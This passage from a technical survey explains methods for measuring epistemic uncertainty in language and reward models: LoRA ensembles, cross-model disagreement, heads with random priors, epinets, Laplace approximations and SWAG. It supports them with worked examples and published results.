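Sharing weights doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because the members' activations differ from the first adapted layer onwards. As with dropout passes, each member needs its own attention cache, but the hardware can read the large matrices once for all five members. On the hardware assumed earlier, an idle server would still take about 14 milliseconds per token, and a server already handling 100 users at a time would take about 70.

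Mühlematter and colleagues measured similar effects with 16 members. Their LoRA ensemble had about 14 times fewer parameters than 16 separate networks, used 9 times less memory and ran over 5 times faster on single images. Both took about the same time to train.

### Results in fine-tuned models

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, built one of the first LoRA ensembles of language models by training five adapters on Meta's open model LLaMA-13B. The model was 25 GB and took about six seconds to load, while an adapter was 30 MB and loaded in a tenth of a second. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the ensemble was usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter. Monte Carlo dropout on one adapter, with the same number of forward passes, improved results only slightly.

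However, the members could all be overconfident together. On a set of four-option science and mathematics questions, the ensemble's log loss was 4.04 nats, whereas giving each option equal probability yields 1.39. The researchers trained on only 411 questions from this subject, for 20 epochs. Very strong weight decay on the $B$ matrices prevented the overconfidence, which ensembling alone did not.

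Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, directly examined the disagreement between ensemble members. They trained five adapters, each with 3.4 million weights, on Mistral-7B. On a set of commonsense questions with 9,741 training examples, single adapters soon began to overfit, but the ensemble overfitted much less because its members were confident in different answers. On two sets of questions about school and university subjects, with about 400 training examples each, the ensemble was no better than one adapter.

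They then gave the commonsense ensemble the science and mathematics questions. Many of its wrong answers combined high entropy with low disagreement, so their uncertainty would count as aleatoric under the usual split. But these questions have definite answers that a better model could have given. The adapters had the same gaps in knowledge, probably because they shared a pretrained model.

Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski (2024), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, adapted BatchEnsemble to a pretrained model. They used Mistral-7B's weights as the shared matrices and drew each member's scaling factors at random around 1, so every member started close to the original model. They updated the shared weights with a single LoRA adapter. Training and serving the ensemble took one GPU.

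They trained simple classifiers to predict from the uncertainty estimates whether the model had made a mistake. In one test, the model had to answer from a passage or reply that it didn't know, and any other reply to an unanswerable question counted as a mistake. Another test used multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The last column shows accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Mistakes about passages, classified correctly | Wrong multiple-choice answers, classified correctly | Multiple-choice accuracy |
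|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 97.8% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| LoRA ensemble | 92.5% | 73.9% | 44.6% |
| Repeated sampling from one model | 92.1% | 69.6% | – |

The 68.0% is less impressive than it looks, because predicting "right" every time would have scored 56.7% if the classifier's test questions had the same mix of right and wrong answers. The LoRA ensemble's 73.9% is a larger improvement over such a constant guess, but it comes from a less accurate model. Arteaga and colleagues suspect that strong weight decay, combined with adapters on every part of the network, hurt that model's answers. A single fine-tuned model got 56.3% of the questions right.

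The 97.8% also depended on the training set, in which a third of the questions were unanswerable. When the researchers trained only on answerable questions and tested whether the uncertainty revealed the unanswerable ones, BatchEnsemble's score fell to 62.4%. The LoRA ensemble scored 63.3% and repeated sampling 62.2%, so neither ensemble was much use for recognising a type of question absent from its training data.

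The most favourable results for LoRA come from images. Mühlematter and colleagues compared 16 adapters with 16 fully fine-tuned networks:

| Test | Single network | Single network with LoRA | 16 fully fine-tuned networks | 16 LoRA adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 100 classes of photographs | 76.6% | 79.6% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy, skin lesions | 84.1% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 88.0% |
| AUROC, detecting unfamiliar images | 0.764 | 0.859 | 0.748 | 0.899 |

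The last row shows how well each system distinguished the familiar kinds of photographs from pictures of house numbers. Each system's score was the highest probability in its prediction, so this test did not measure disagreement. One LoRA network did better than the 16 fully fine-tuned networks, and adding 15 more adapters accounted for less than a third of the improvement over the single ordinary network. Much of the benefit therefore came from fine-tuning with LoRA rather than from the ensemble.

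In the same study, BatchEnsemble was 68.8% accurate on the 100 classes, which was worse than a single network. On the one language task, judging whether film reviews were positive, the fully fine-tuned ensemble was slightly more accurate than the LoRA ensemble.

### Which ensemble to compare with

Mühlematter and colleagues report that their LoRA members disagreed more than the fully fine-tuned ones, whereas Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found LoRA pairs much too similar. The findings differ partly because the two groups used different baselines.

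In the image experiments, all 16 fully fine-tuned networks started from the same pretrained network, so they were a late-branched ensemble, and their weights stayed close to the starting point. The adapters made larger changes in nearly unrelated directions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared their adapters with models that shared no training, and found that LoRA pairs kept only 9% to 18% of those models' spread. An ensemble can therefore vary more than other ensembles with the same pretraining and still vary far less than independent models.

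The baseline doesn't explain everything, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared LoRA with full training from the same checkpoint. The LoRA pairs had a quarter to half as much spread, even when the rank was half the layer's width. The task may matter here. The character-level models kept training on the same kind of text, so an adapter had little new to learn, while the image networks had to learn new classes, which they could do in many ways. The optimiser settings also differed between the LoRA and full-training runs, so the result can't be attributed to the adapters alone.

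The right baseline depends on which errors the developer wants to find. If a company fine-tunes a model to sort insurance claims, adapters can disagree about claims that the training examples leave ambiguous. They are much less likely to reveal an error they all inherited from pretraining. Pretraining each ensemble member independently would help reveal such errors, but it would cost several thousand times as much as fine-tuning.

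### Sampling one model many times

Many systems avoid ensembles and instead ask one model the same question several times. The answers can differ because language models choose each token at random according to its probability. Self-consistency methods treat agreement among the answers as a sign of confidence.

Semantic entropy, described earlier, puts "Lyon" and "in the city of Lyon" in the same group because they mean the same thing. If six of ten answers name Lyon, three name Paris and one names Nice, the entropy over the groups is 0.90 nats. If all ten name Lyon, the entropy is zero.

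If a model answers "Lyon" every time, the entropy of its sampled answers is zero whether or not Lyon is correct, so the model can appear certain when it is wrong. More samples give a better estimate of the model's own distribution of answers, but they don't show whether that distribution is right. An ensemble's uncertainty can be split into the average entropy of its members and the disagreement between them. Repeated sampling from one model measures only that model's entropy, because measuring disagreement requires at least two members.

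### Models that other people trained

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, gets the missing members from other developers. The method samples answers from the model in question and from several others of similar size. It then scores how similar the answers are in meaning, for instance by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. This gives three quantities:

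- aleatoric score = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers;
- total score = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of the other models;
- epistemic score = total score − aleatoric score.

Here is how they work in an idealised case, where answers with the same meaning have a similarity of 1 and all others 0.

| Case | Aleatoric score | Total score | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|
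| Every model always gives the same answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model repeats one answer, and a fifth of the others' answers match it | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Every model splits evenly between the same two answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Self-consistency would treat the top two rows alike. The epistemic score, unlike mutual information, can be negative. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and the other models always give the first, the score is −0.08.

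The main experiments used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The ten tasks included factual questions, mathematics, translation and summaries. A larger model judged whether the answers were correct. The total score used two answers from each of the five models, and the aleatoric score used ten from a single model, so both took ten generations per question.

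Averaged over the five models, the total score separated right from wrong answers better than the aleatoric score on every task. The largest gains in AUROC were 0.15 on questions that combine facts from several documents, 0.14 on questions within a conversation and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. When Mistral's model was tested, the average AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best of the other methods, which included semantic entropy. The method also raised AUROC on short factual questions for two larger commercial models, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

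The improvement matters when a system can decline to answer. On questions that draw on several documents, a system that answered only the 80% it was most certain about got 66.2% of those right using the aleatoric score and 69.2% using the total score.

The epistemic score can't replace the aleatoric one: used alone to decide which questions to skip, it did better on only three of the ten tasks. It works best when a question has one correct answer that most of the models can produce, because their correct answers then match while their wrong answers vary. Two good summaries of an article can differ greatly, so disagreement between summaries often doesn't indicate an error. If the models are strong on different questions, a correct answer from one may be scored as uncertain because the others get the question wrong.

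Borrowed models need no training by the developer, and the extra memory can be small. Four borrowed models of 8 billion parameters take 64 GB in total at 16 bits per parameter. If the 70-billion-parameter reference model and the four borrowed models each write two answers of the same length, the total is $4.1 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token of answer length. Ten answers from the reference model alone would take $1.4 \times 10^{12}$, more than three times as much. The borrowed models can run at the same time as the reference model, but each must generate full answers, which is slower than scoring one finished answer.

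A smaller model may still help estimate a larger model's uncertainty. In one test, adding a single model less than half the size of the one being evaluated improved AUROC, although adding larger and more capable models improved it more. Disagreement between the two models becomes harder to interpret as the gap in ability grows, because the weaker model may disagree only because the question is too hard for it.

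Models from different companies vary in their training text, design and fine-tuning, so they should share fewer errors than adapters on one model. This fits the earlier finding that pairs of Qwen models from different generations revealed a larger share of their error than pairs that differed only in their random seeds. But companies use much of the same web text, and some train their models on the output of others. A false claim that appears often enough online can therefore lead all five models to the same wrong answer, and the epistemic score for that answer will be close to zero.

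## Many small heads on one network

Ensemble members can share even more than they do in LoRA ensembles. They can share the whole backbone and differ only in the small head that produces the output. The system then runs each input through the backbone once and passes the resulting features to every head.

The saving is largest for reward models, whose output is a single number. Suppose a developer adds 100 ensemble members to the 70-billion-parameter reference model. Each member has one trained head and one frozen head, with the layer sizes of a Google DeepMind system described below, and the 100 members have 1.16 billion weights in total. The table compares them with four extra full-size reward models, assuming both are trained on a million comparisons and score 500-token answers.

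| Account | Four extra reward models | 100 members made of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training compute (operations) | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Extra memory for weights | 560 GB | 2.3 GB |
| Extra compute per token (operations) | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |
| Extra delay | none to four times as long | about 0.2 milliseconds |

The heads add so little computation partly because they run only once per answer, on the features at the end of the answer. Heads that predict the next token are much larger. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 8,192 features, each has about a billion weights, so 100 of them would have more weights than the model itself.

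### Why the heads come to agree

Separately trained networks end up in different basins of the loss, where they learn different features. Heads on one frozen backbone share the same features and usually the same labels. A linear head outputs a weighted sum of those features, and with the usual losses and some weight decay, only one set of weights is optimal, so training brings every linear head to the same weights wherever it started. Heads with hidden layers can end up with different weights, but the loss doesn't reward them for making different predictions.

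Chenreddy and Delage (2026) describe the extreme case in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They train a network to represent a distribution of possible values for each action, and note that the distribution can collapse to a single estimate without regularisation or a prior.

The heads should agree where the data determine the answer, but their agreement is misleading where there are no data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband et al.) considers an agent that has never received a reward. Its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in states the agent has never visited, so there is no disagreement to guide exploration.

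Their remedy is to add a frozen random network, the prior, to each member. Member $k$ outputs

$$f_k(x) + p_k(x),$$

where training adjusts $f_k$ and never changes the prior $p_k$. Where there are labels, $f_k$ learns to cancel the random part. Elsewhere it has no reason to, so the members' predictions stay apart. The other option is to penalise each head for moving away from its random starting weights, as in anchored ensembles.

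### A worked example

Suppose a reward model's backbone produces three features, one each for answers in English, Welsh and Basque. Each feature is 1 if the answer is in its language and 0 otherwise. The training data contain 99 rated answers in English, one in Welsh and none in Basque, and every rating is 1.

Each member has a trained weight $w$ and a frozen random weight $p$ for each language, and its score is $p + w$. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of $w^2$. With $n$ ratings, the result is

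$$\text{score} = \frac{n + p}{n + 1}.$$

| Language | Ratings | Every head, without priors | Member with $p = 1$ | Member with $p = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Welsh | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Basque | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Without priors, the heads agree as completely on Basque as on English. With priors, the gap between the two members is 0.02 for English, 1 for Welsh and 2 for Basque. Removing $p$ and pulling $w$ towards a random starting value of 1 or −1 gives exactly the same scores.

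The disagreement is still too small where there are a few ratings. If the prior weights and the noise in each rating both have variance 1, the correct variance of a score is $1/(n+1)$, but the members' scores vary by only $1/(n+1)^2$. For Welsh, which has one rating, that is a quarter instead of a half, the same shortfall that anchored ensembles had. The missing $n/(n+1)^2$ comes from noise in the ratings, and training each member on ratings with its own random noise added restores it.

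| Language | Correct variance | Priors only | Priors and noisy ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Welsh | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Basque | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure, with either frozen priors or the pull, gives exact posterior samples for any linear model with normally distributed noise and prior weights.

In deep networks the two methods are no longer equivalent. Osband and colleagues compared them on a task in which an agent must choose "right" $N$ times in a row. Each step gives a small negative reward and only the last gives a positive one, so an agent that explores at random needs on the order of $2^N$ attempts. They tried values of $N$ up to 60 with ensembles of 20 small networks. Only the ensemble with frozen priors learned the long versions, and its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. The pull on the weights made little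 difference. They suggest that in a large network, such a penalty may do little to control the outputs.

They also tried priors with heads on a shared backbone in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where hundreds of steps can pass between rewards. How well the agent explored depended strongly on the scale of the priors, which the developer has to choose, as in anchored ensembles.

### Epistemic neural networks and the epinet

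Attaching 100 heads to one backbone is one way to get many predictions from it. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues define a more general class of networks that take an extra random input $z$, called the epistemic index. The variation in the output $f(x,z)$ across values of $z$ represents epistemic uncertainty. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both belong to this class, with $z$ as the member's number in an ensemble and the mask in dropout.

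To predict the labels of several inputs together, a network uses the same $z$ for all of them and then averages over $z$. For the rabbit-or-duck drawing described earlier, a network that gives each label 50%, whatever $z$ is, assigns a probability of 25% to two people in a row answering "rabbit". A network that gives "rabbit" 95% for half the values of $z$ and 5% for the other half assigns 45%. Both networks have a loss of 0.693 nats on a single answer, but if both people say "rabbit", their losses on the pair are 1.386 and 0.793 nats respectively. Osband and colleagues call the loss on several answers together the joint log loss, and prove that a network can have a low loss on single answers and still support decisions no better than random guessing.

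Their design, the epinet, is a small network attached to an ordinary one:

$$f(x,z) = \underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{base}} + \underbrace{\sigma^{L}(\phi(x), z)}_{\text{learnable}} + \underbrace{\sigma^{P}(\phi(x), z)}_{\text{fixed prior}}.$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the ordinary output, $\phi(x)$ is a set of features from the backbone, and $z$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution. The learnable part starts near zero and adjusts to the data. The fixed part plays the same role as the frozen priors above. Training the epinet doesn't change the backbone, because the method blocks gradients through $\phi(x)$. Evaluating another $z$ requires only another pass through the epinet.

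For each class, the learnable part produces one number per entry of $z$, multiplies each number by its entry and adds up the results. This makes it practical for large vocabularies. With 50 hidden units, 30 entries in $z$ and 128,000 tokens, an epinet would need about 0.19 billion weights. A prior of the same shape would double that, bringing the total to about 0.5% of the reference model's weights.

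Osband and colleagues added an epinet of this size to an image classifier trained on ImageNet, keeping the classifier's weights frozen. The combined model had a far lower joint log loss than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, with fewer parameters than two of those classifiers. Adding the epinet hardly changed accuracy. Joint log loss measures how well a model's predictions account for what it could learn from more labels, so this result doesn't establish that an epinet detects more wrong answers than an ensemble.

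Some later results also favor epinets. He (2022) used an epinet on the language model BERT to choose which examples to label, and reported matching other methods on a sentence-comparison task with half the data. Muhammad and Lahlou (2025), in *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*, compared epinets with plain heads, without priors, on a shared network. On a grid of 64 squares, the epinets learned much more accurately where the rewards lie. But on a grid of 256 squares with limited training, the standard epinet did poorly, and only a modified version found all four rewarding regions.

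The design has little theoretical support. Osband and colleagues prove that an epinet approaches the exact Bayesian answer in linear regression as $z$ gets longer. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) calls the architecture "rather peculiar" and its extension from linear models to neural networks ad hoc, but acknowledges that it performs well.

### Choosing which answers people compare

The largest published test of such heads in a language model comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used them to reduce the number of human judgements needed to train a model from preferences. In this kind of training, a reward model gives answers $A$ and $B$ the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and predicts that a person will prefer $A$ with probability

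$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}.$$

The reward model and the language model it trains both started from a Gemma model with about nine billion parameters. The reward model had one main head and 100 members, each made of a trained head and a frozen prior. Training went through batches of 64 prompts:

1. The current language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
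2. Each of the 100 members predicts a preference for every pair. The system sends off the pair whose predicted probability varies most between members.
3. The resulting choices update the main head and the backbone.
4. The same choices update the 100 trained heads one by one, with the backbone frozen.
5. The language model learns from the main head's scores, and the next batch begins.

The variance, like the entropy-based measure of disagreement, is zero if every member gives a pair 50%. The members would then probably learn little from the choice.

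In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about water in vegetables is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." They picked these pairs with the initial reward model, before it had learned from any choices. The variance therefore came entirely from the heads' random weights, which tend to give similar scores to answers with similar features.

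All 100 heads learn from the same choices, without added noise. In the three-language example, their disagreement therefore shrinks too fast as ratings accumulate, but the ranking of the languages stays the same, and picking the most uncertain pair requires only a ranking.

### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the full method matched offline training on 200,000. Offline training collects every choice before it updates the language model, so the two methods differ in more than their use of uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues tested two methods in between:

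| Method | Language model that writes the answers | Pair sent for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | the original model | two random answers |
| Periodic | a new version after every 25,600 choices | two random answers |
| Online | updated after every 64 choices | two at random from 16 |
| Full method | updated after every 64 choices | the pair of 16 with the highest variance |

Comparing the bottom two rows isolates the benefit of choosing by variance. The main head also changed, from a linear layer to a network with hidden layers, but that change didn't help the other methods. Online learning alone did much better than offline training, and choosing by variance brought a further large improvement. The tenfold saving comes from both, so only part of it is due to the uncertainty estimates.

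Asghari and colleagues also had to add a small constant to the language model's training signal, because without it the performance of online learning collapsed after some number of batches. The full method needs fewer human judgements than offline training but more compute, since it generates at least 16 answers for each choice instead of two.

An earlier experiment separates the two effects more cleanly because it kept the language model fixed. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) trained only a reward model, on frozen features from Google's small Gemini Nano model, and used it to pick the best of 100 answers. Methods that used uncertainty could reach a given performance with far fewer preference choices than the best method that didn't.

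Results also depended on how the system used the uncertainty. Picking the pair of answers with the highest variance did worse than double Thompson sampling, which draws two ensemble members at random and selects the answer each one scores highest. Dwaracherla and colleagues explain that the variance rule can waste choices on answers already known to be poor. The 2026 system still uses the variance rule, which may do less harm there because the language model keeps improving and writes fewer poor answers.

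The 2026 comparisons used a reward model in place of human raters. The model, based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, made the choices and also judged the final answers. The results therefore show how quickly the method learns one consistent set of preferences. Real raters differ from one another, and part of the variation in their choices is unrelated to what the model being trained has yet to learn.

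Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, with a million choices doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each method's win rate against the original model with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond the data. If the saving is tenfold at 20,000 choices and 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the full method as for offline training. Changing that ratio by 10% in either direction moves the projected saving to about 430-fold or 2,300-fold.

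### Recounting the added parameters

Asghari and colleagues put the increase in parameters at "well under 5%". This figure can be checked using the layer widths they give. Each trained head has two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and each prior has two of 256. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) lists a feature width of 3,584 for the nine-billion-parameter model, and *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) lists the model's exact size as 9,242,164,736 parameters.

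| Part | Weights in each (millions) | Number | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main head | 4.72 | 1 | 5 |
| Trained heads | 4.72 | 100 | 472 |
| Frozen priors | 0.98 | 100 | 98 |
| All | | 201 | 575 |

The total is 6.2% of the model, and the 100 trained heads alone make up 5.1%. The stated widths therefore don't match the stated percentage, unless the heads take a smaller input than the full set of features. The discrepancy hardly affects the case for the method, because at 16 bits per weight the heads take 1.15 GB, while 99 more copies of the whole reward model would take about 1,830 GB.

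### Which kind of head works best

Most work on uncertain reward models tries only one method. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four:

- an ensemble of small heads with hidden layers, each pulled towards its random start;
- an ensemble of LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head;
- Monte Carlo dropout just before the output layer of a fine-tuned language model, whose token probabilities imply a reward;
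- a single linear head with a Bayesian posterior over its weights.

Heads can also give different scores while predicting the same preferences, because preferences depend only on the differences between scores. Adding a constant to all of a head's scores doesn't change its predictions. If one head scores two answers 2 and 1 and another scores them 12 and 11, both predict a 73% preference for the first answer, but their scores for that answer have a standard deviation of 7. *RewardUQ* corrects for this by adding a penalty that keeps scores near zero. The Google DeepMind system avoids the problem by measuring the variance of the preference instead of the score.

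The Bayesian linear head needs no ensemble. If $d_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, the method builds the matrix

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i d_i d_i^{T}$$

and gives an answer with features $\phi$ an uncertainty of $\sqrt{\phi^{T} H^{-1} \phi}$. The result is large for features that have rarely differed between the compared answers. Applied to single ratings with $\lambda = 1$, the same formula gives the correct variance of $1/(n+1)$ in the three-language example. For the reference model, $H$ has 67 million entries.

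To compare the methods, *RewardUQ* turns each uncertainty into an interval around the score and calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. Its ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

$$\frac{\text{confident and right}}{\text{right} + 0.2 \times \text{wrong}} - \frac{\text{confident and wrong}}{\text{wrong} + 0.2 \times \text{right}}.$$

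For example, suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, and is confident about 400 of its right answers and 40 of its wrong ones. Its ranking score is 0.476 − 0.111 = 0.365. A separate measure checks calibration, including whether the observed frequencies fall between the upper and lower limits on the predicted preferences.

The researchers trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested on a fourth. They used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and versions that other developers had already tuned as reward models on 26 million comparisons.

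The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it after training on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three training sets. Calibration was similar for all four methods. The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of method. On the general-purpose Qwen3 models, both methods with a fixed backbone did worse than LoRA and dropout, which fine-tune inside the network. The fixed-backbone methods improved significantly on backbones already tuned as reward models.

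The ranking score partly measures accuracy, so some of that improvement may come from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* also didn't test whether a higher ranking score leads to better results when the reward model is used to train a language model.

### What the heads cannot detect

If the backbone gives two inputs the same features, each head gives both inputs the same output. The estimated uncertainty is therefore the same for both, whatever heads or priors on those features are used.

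Suppose a reward model was trained on 99 well-rated legal answers that cite real court cases, and its features don't encode whether a case exists. An answer that cites an invented case then has the same features as the others. By the calculation in the worked example, the heads' scores for it have a variance of 0.01, the same as for a sound answer. Each member of a full ensemble learns its own features, so some members might distinguish the two answers and disagree with the rest.

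The Google DeepMind system updates its backbone, which can add missing features over time. Until they are added, the heads' outputs don't show that they are missing. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the reward model as future work.

The ImageNet epinet did this to a small extent. Part of its fixed prior consisted of random networks that took the image as input instead of the backbone's features. Two images with the same features could then get different random outputs, which the learnable part couldn't fully cancel because it had only the features. But random networks respond to differences between images whether or not those differences matter for the answer.

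Another option is to give each member its own copy of the last few layers as well as its own head. If five members each have their own copy of the last 8 of the reference model's 80 layers, this adds about 28 billion parameters (56 GB) and increases compute per token by 40%. The members could then learn different features in those layers, but they would still share any gaps in the features that the first 72 layers compute.

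## Estimates from the weights around one trained model

A developer can also estimate epistemic uncertainty from how far a trained network's weights could move while still fitting the data. If small changes within that range would alter an output a lot, the data do not determine that output well. These methods need only one trained network, and some account for uncertainty in the backbone's weights, unlike methods that use small heads.

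### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation treats the trained weights as the peak of a Gaussian distribution and takes the width of that distribution from the curvature of the loss. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied it to language models. It has four steps:

1. Training minimises a total loss $L(\theta)$, made up of the log loss summed over all training examples and a weight-decay penalty. This is minus the logarithm of the posterior density, apart from a constant, so the trained weights $\theta^*$ are at a peak of the posterior.
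2. The slope is zero at the peak, so the loss nearby is roughly a bowl:
$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^{T}H(\theta-\theta^*).$$
The curvature matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss.
3. A density whose negative logarithm is a bowl of this kind is a Gaussian with mean $\theta^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. It is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is flat.
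4. For small changes in the weights, an output $f$ changes by $g^{T}(\theta-\theta^*)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Its variance is therefore
$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] \approx g^{T}H^{-1}g.$$

An output is uncertain, by this formula, if it depends strongly on weights that the data barely constrain.

Suppose a reward model has two weights. It adds one to the score if an answer is long, and the other if the answer cites sources. All 50 rated answers in the training data were both long and sourced. If the noise in each rating and the prior for each weight have variance 1, then

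$$H = \begin{pmatrix}51 & 50\\ 50 & 51\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{101}\begin{pmatrix}51 & -50\\ -50 & 51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The ratings determine the sum of the two weights quite precisely but don't constrain how it is divided between them. The third column of the table shows the formula's results, and the last two show the results under simplifications described below.

| Predicted quantity | $g$ | Variance | Diagonal of $H$ only | Equal widths |
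|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a long answer with sources | (1, 1) | 0.020 | 0.039 | 2 |
| Score of a long answer without sources | (1, 0) | 0.505 | 0.020 | 1 |
| Lead of a long, unsourced answer over a short, sourced one | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.039 | 2 |

The formula is exact here because the loss is quadratic in the weights and the score is linear in them. In a neural network, both conditions hold only approximately.

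A network's second derivatives can also be negative, which would imply negative variances. Yang and colleagues therefore replace the curvature of the log loss with the Fisher information. This is a sum over all training examples of a matrix formed by multiplying the gradient of each possible answer's log probability by itself, then averaging over the answers according to the model's predicted probabilities.

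### Shrinking the curvature matrix

For the 70-billion-parameter reference model, $H$ has $(7\times10^{10})^2 \approx 5\times10^{21}$ entries, and storing them would take as much memory as 70 billion copies of the model. Inverting $H$ by standard methods would take roughly $3\times10^{32}$ operations, more than 50 million times the compute used for pretraining.

There are several ways to reduce it:

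- **Diagonal.** Keep only each weight's own curvature, which takes as many numbers as the model has weights. This ignores correlations. In the reward example, it makes the second variance 26 times too small and the third 51 times too small.
- **Kronecker-factored.** Treat each layer separately, and store one matrix for correlations among its inputs and another for correlations among the gradients at its outputs. The curvature for any pair of weights is then a product of one entry from each. An 8,192 by 8,192 layer needs 134 million numbers instead of $4.5\times10^{15}$.
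- **Last layer only.** Treat everything before the output layer as certain. For a reward model, this is close to the Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ*. The output layer of a large language model can have a billion weights, so it needs a further reduction.
- **Adapters only.** Freeze the pretrained model and treat only the LoRA weights as uncertain. The reference model's adapters have about 16 million weights, so their full matrix would still take about 540 terabytes at 16 bits per entry.

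It's unclear how much these reductions lower accuracy. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, cite an earlier comparison in which the diagonal and last-layer versions often predicted as well as more faithful versions. In Yang and colleagues' language-model adapters, however, the diagonal version brought no consistent improvement, and the last-layer version helped on only some datasets.

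### Widths from late training steps

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to weights saved near the end of training, so it doesn't need to calculate curvature. During this period, it sets the learning rate high enough for the weights to keep moving around a region of low loss, and saves them at intervals. The Gaussian is centred on the average of the saved weights, and their scatter determines its width. The usual version combines each weight's own variance with correlations estimated from about 20 saved copies. To make a prediction, SWAG draws several complete sets of weights from the Gaussian and averages the resulting outputs.

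SWAG needs only one training run with some extra steps, but it saves little memory. For the reference model, the averages and variances take up 280 GB, and the 20 saved copies take up another 2,800 GB. Drawing five sets of weights in advance and deleting everything else would reduce the total to 700 GB, the same as an ensemble of five.

The width also depends on training settings such as the learning rate. For a single weight with curvature $h$, a small learning rate $\eta$ and gradient noise of variance $s^2$, the scatter settles at a variance of about $\eta s^2/(2h)$. Doubling the learning rate therefore doubles the reported variance even when the data stay the same. The dropout rate similarly sets the variance in Monte Carlo dropout.

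### Bayesian adapters for language models

Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, fine-tunes adapters as usual and then fits a Kronecker-factored Gaussian to the adapter weights. One of the two factors for each adapter matrix would be about as large as the frozen layer, so the method stores a low-rank version of that factor. Fitting the Gaussian added 1–5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning.

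At inference, the method runs the network once and computes a gradient for each possible answer. It then samples many sets of answer scores without rerunning the network, which takes little compute. Computing a gradient for each answer is practical for four multiple-choice options but not for 128,000 tokens.

Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 7B with six sets of commonsense and reading questions. They measured calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points. These are the results on the smaller Winogrande set, where the model chooses which of two names fits a sentence:

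| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 67.4% | 31.2% | 3.15 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 67.8% | 29.4% | 2.81 |
| Three adapters | 68.0% | 24.7% | 2.46 |
| Laplace, output layer only | 67.4% | 22.8% | 0.98 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 67.3% | 2.1% | 0.60 |

The single adapter's probabilities scored far worse than answering 50/50 every time, which would give a log loss of 0.69 nats. Laplace-LoRA corrected most of the adapter's overconfidence but did not make its answers more accurate.

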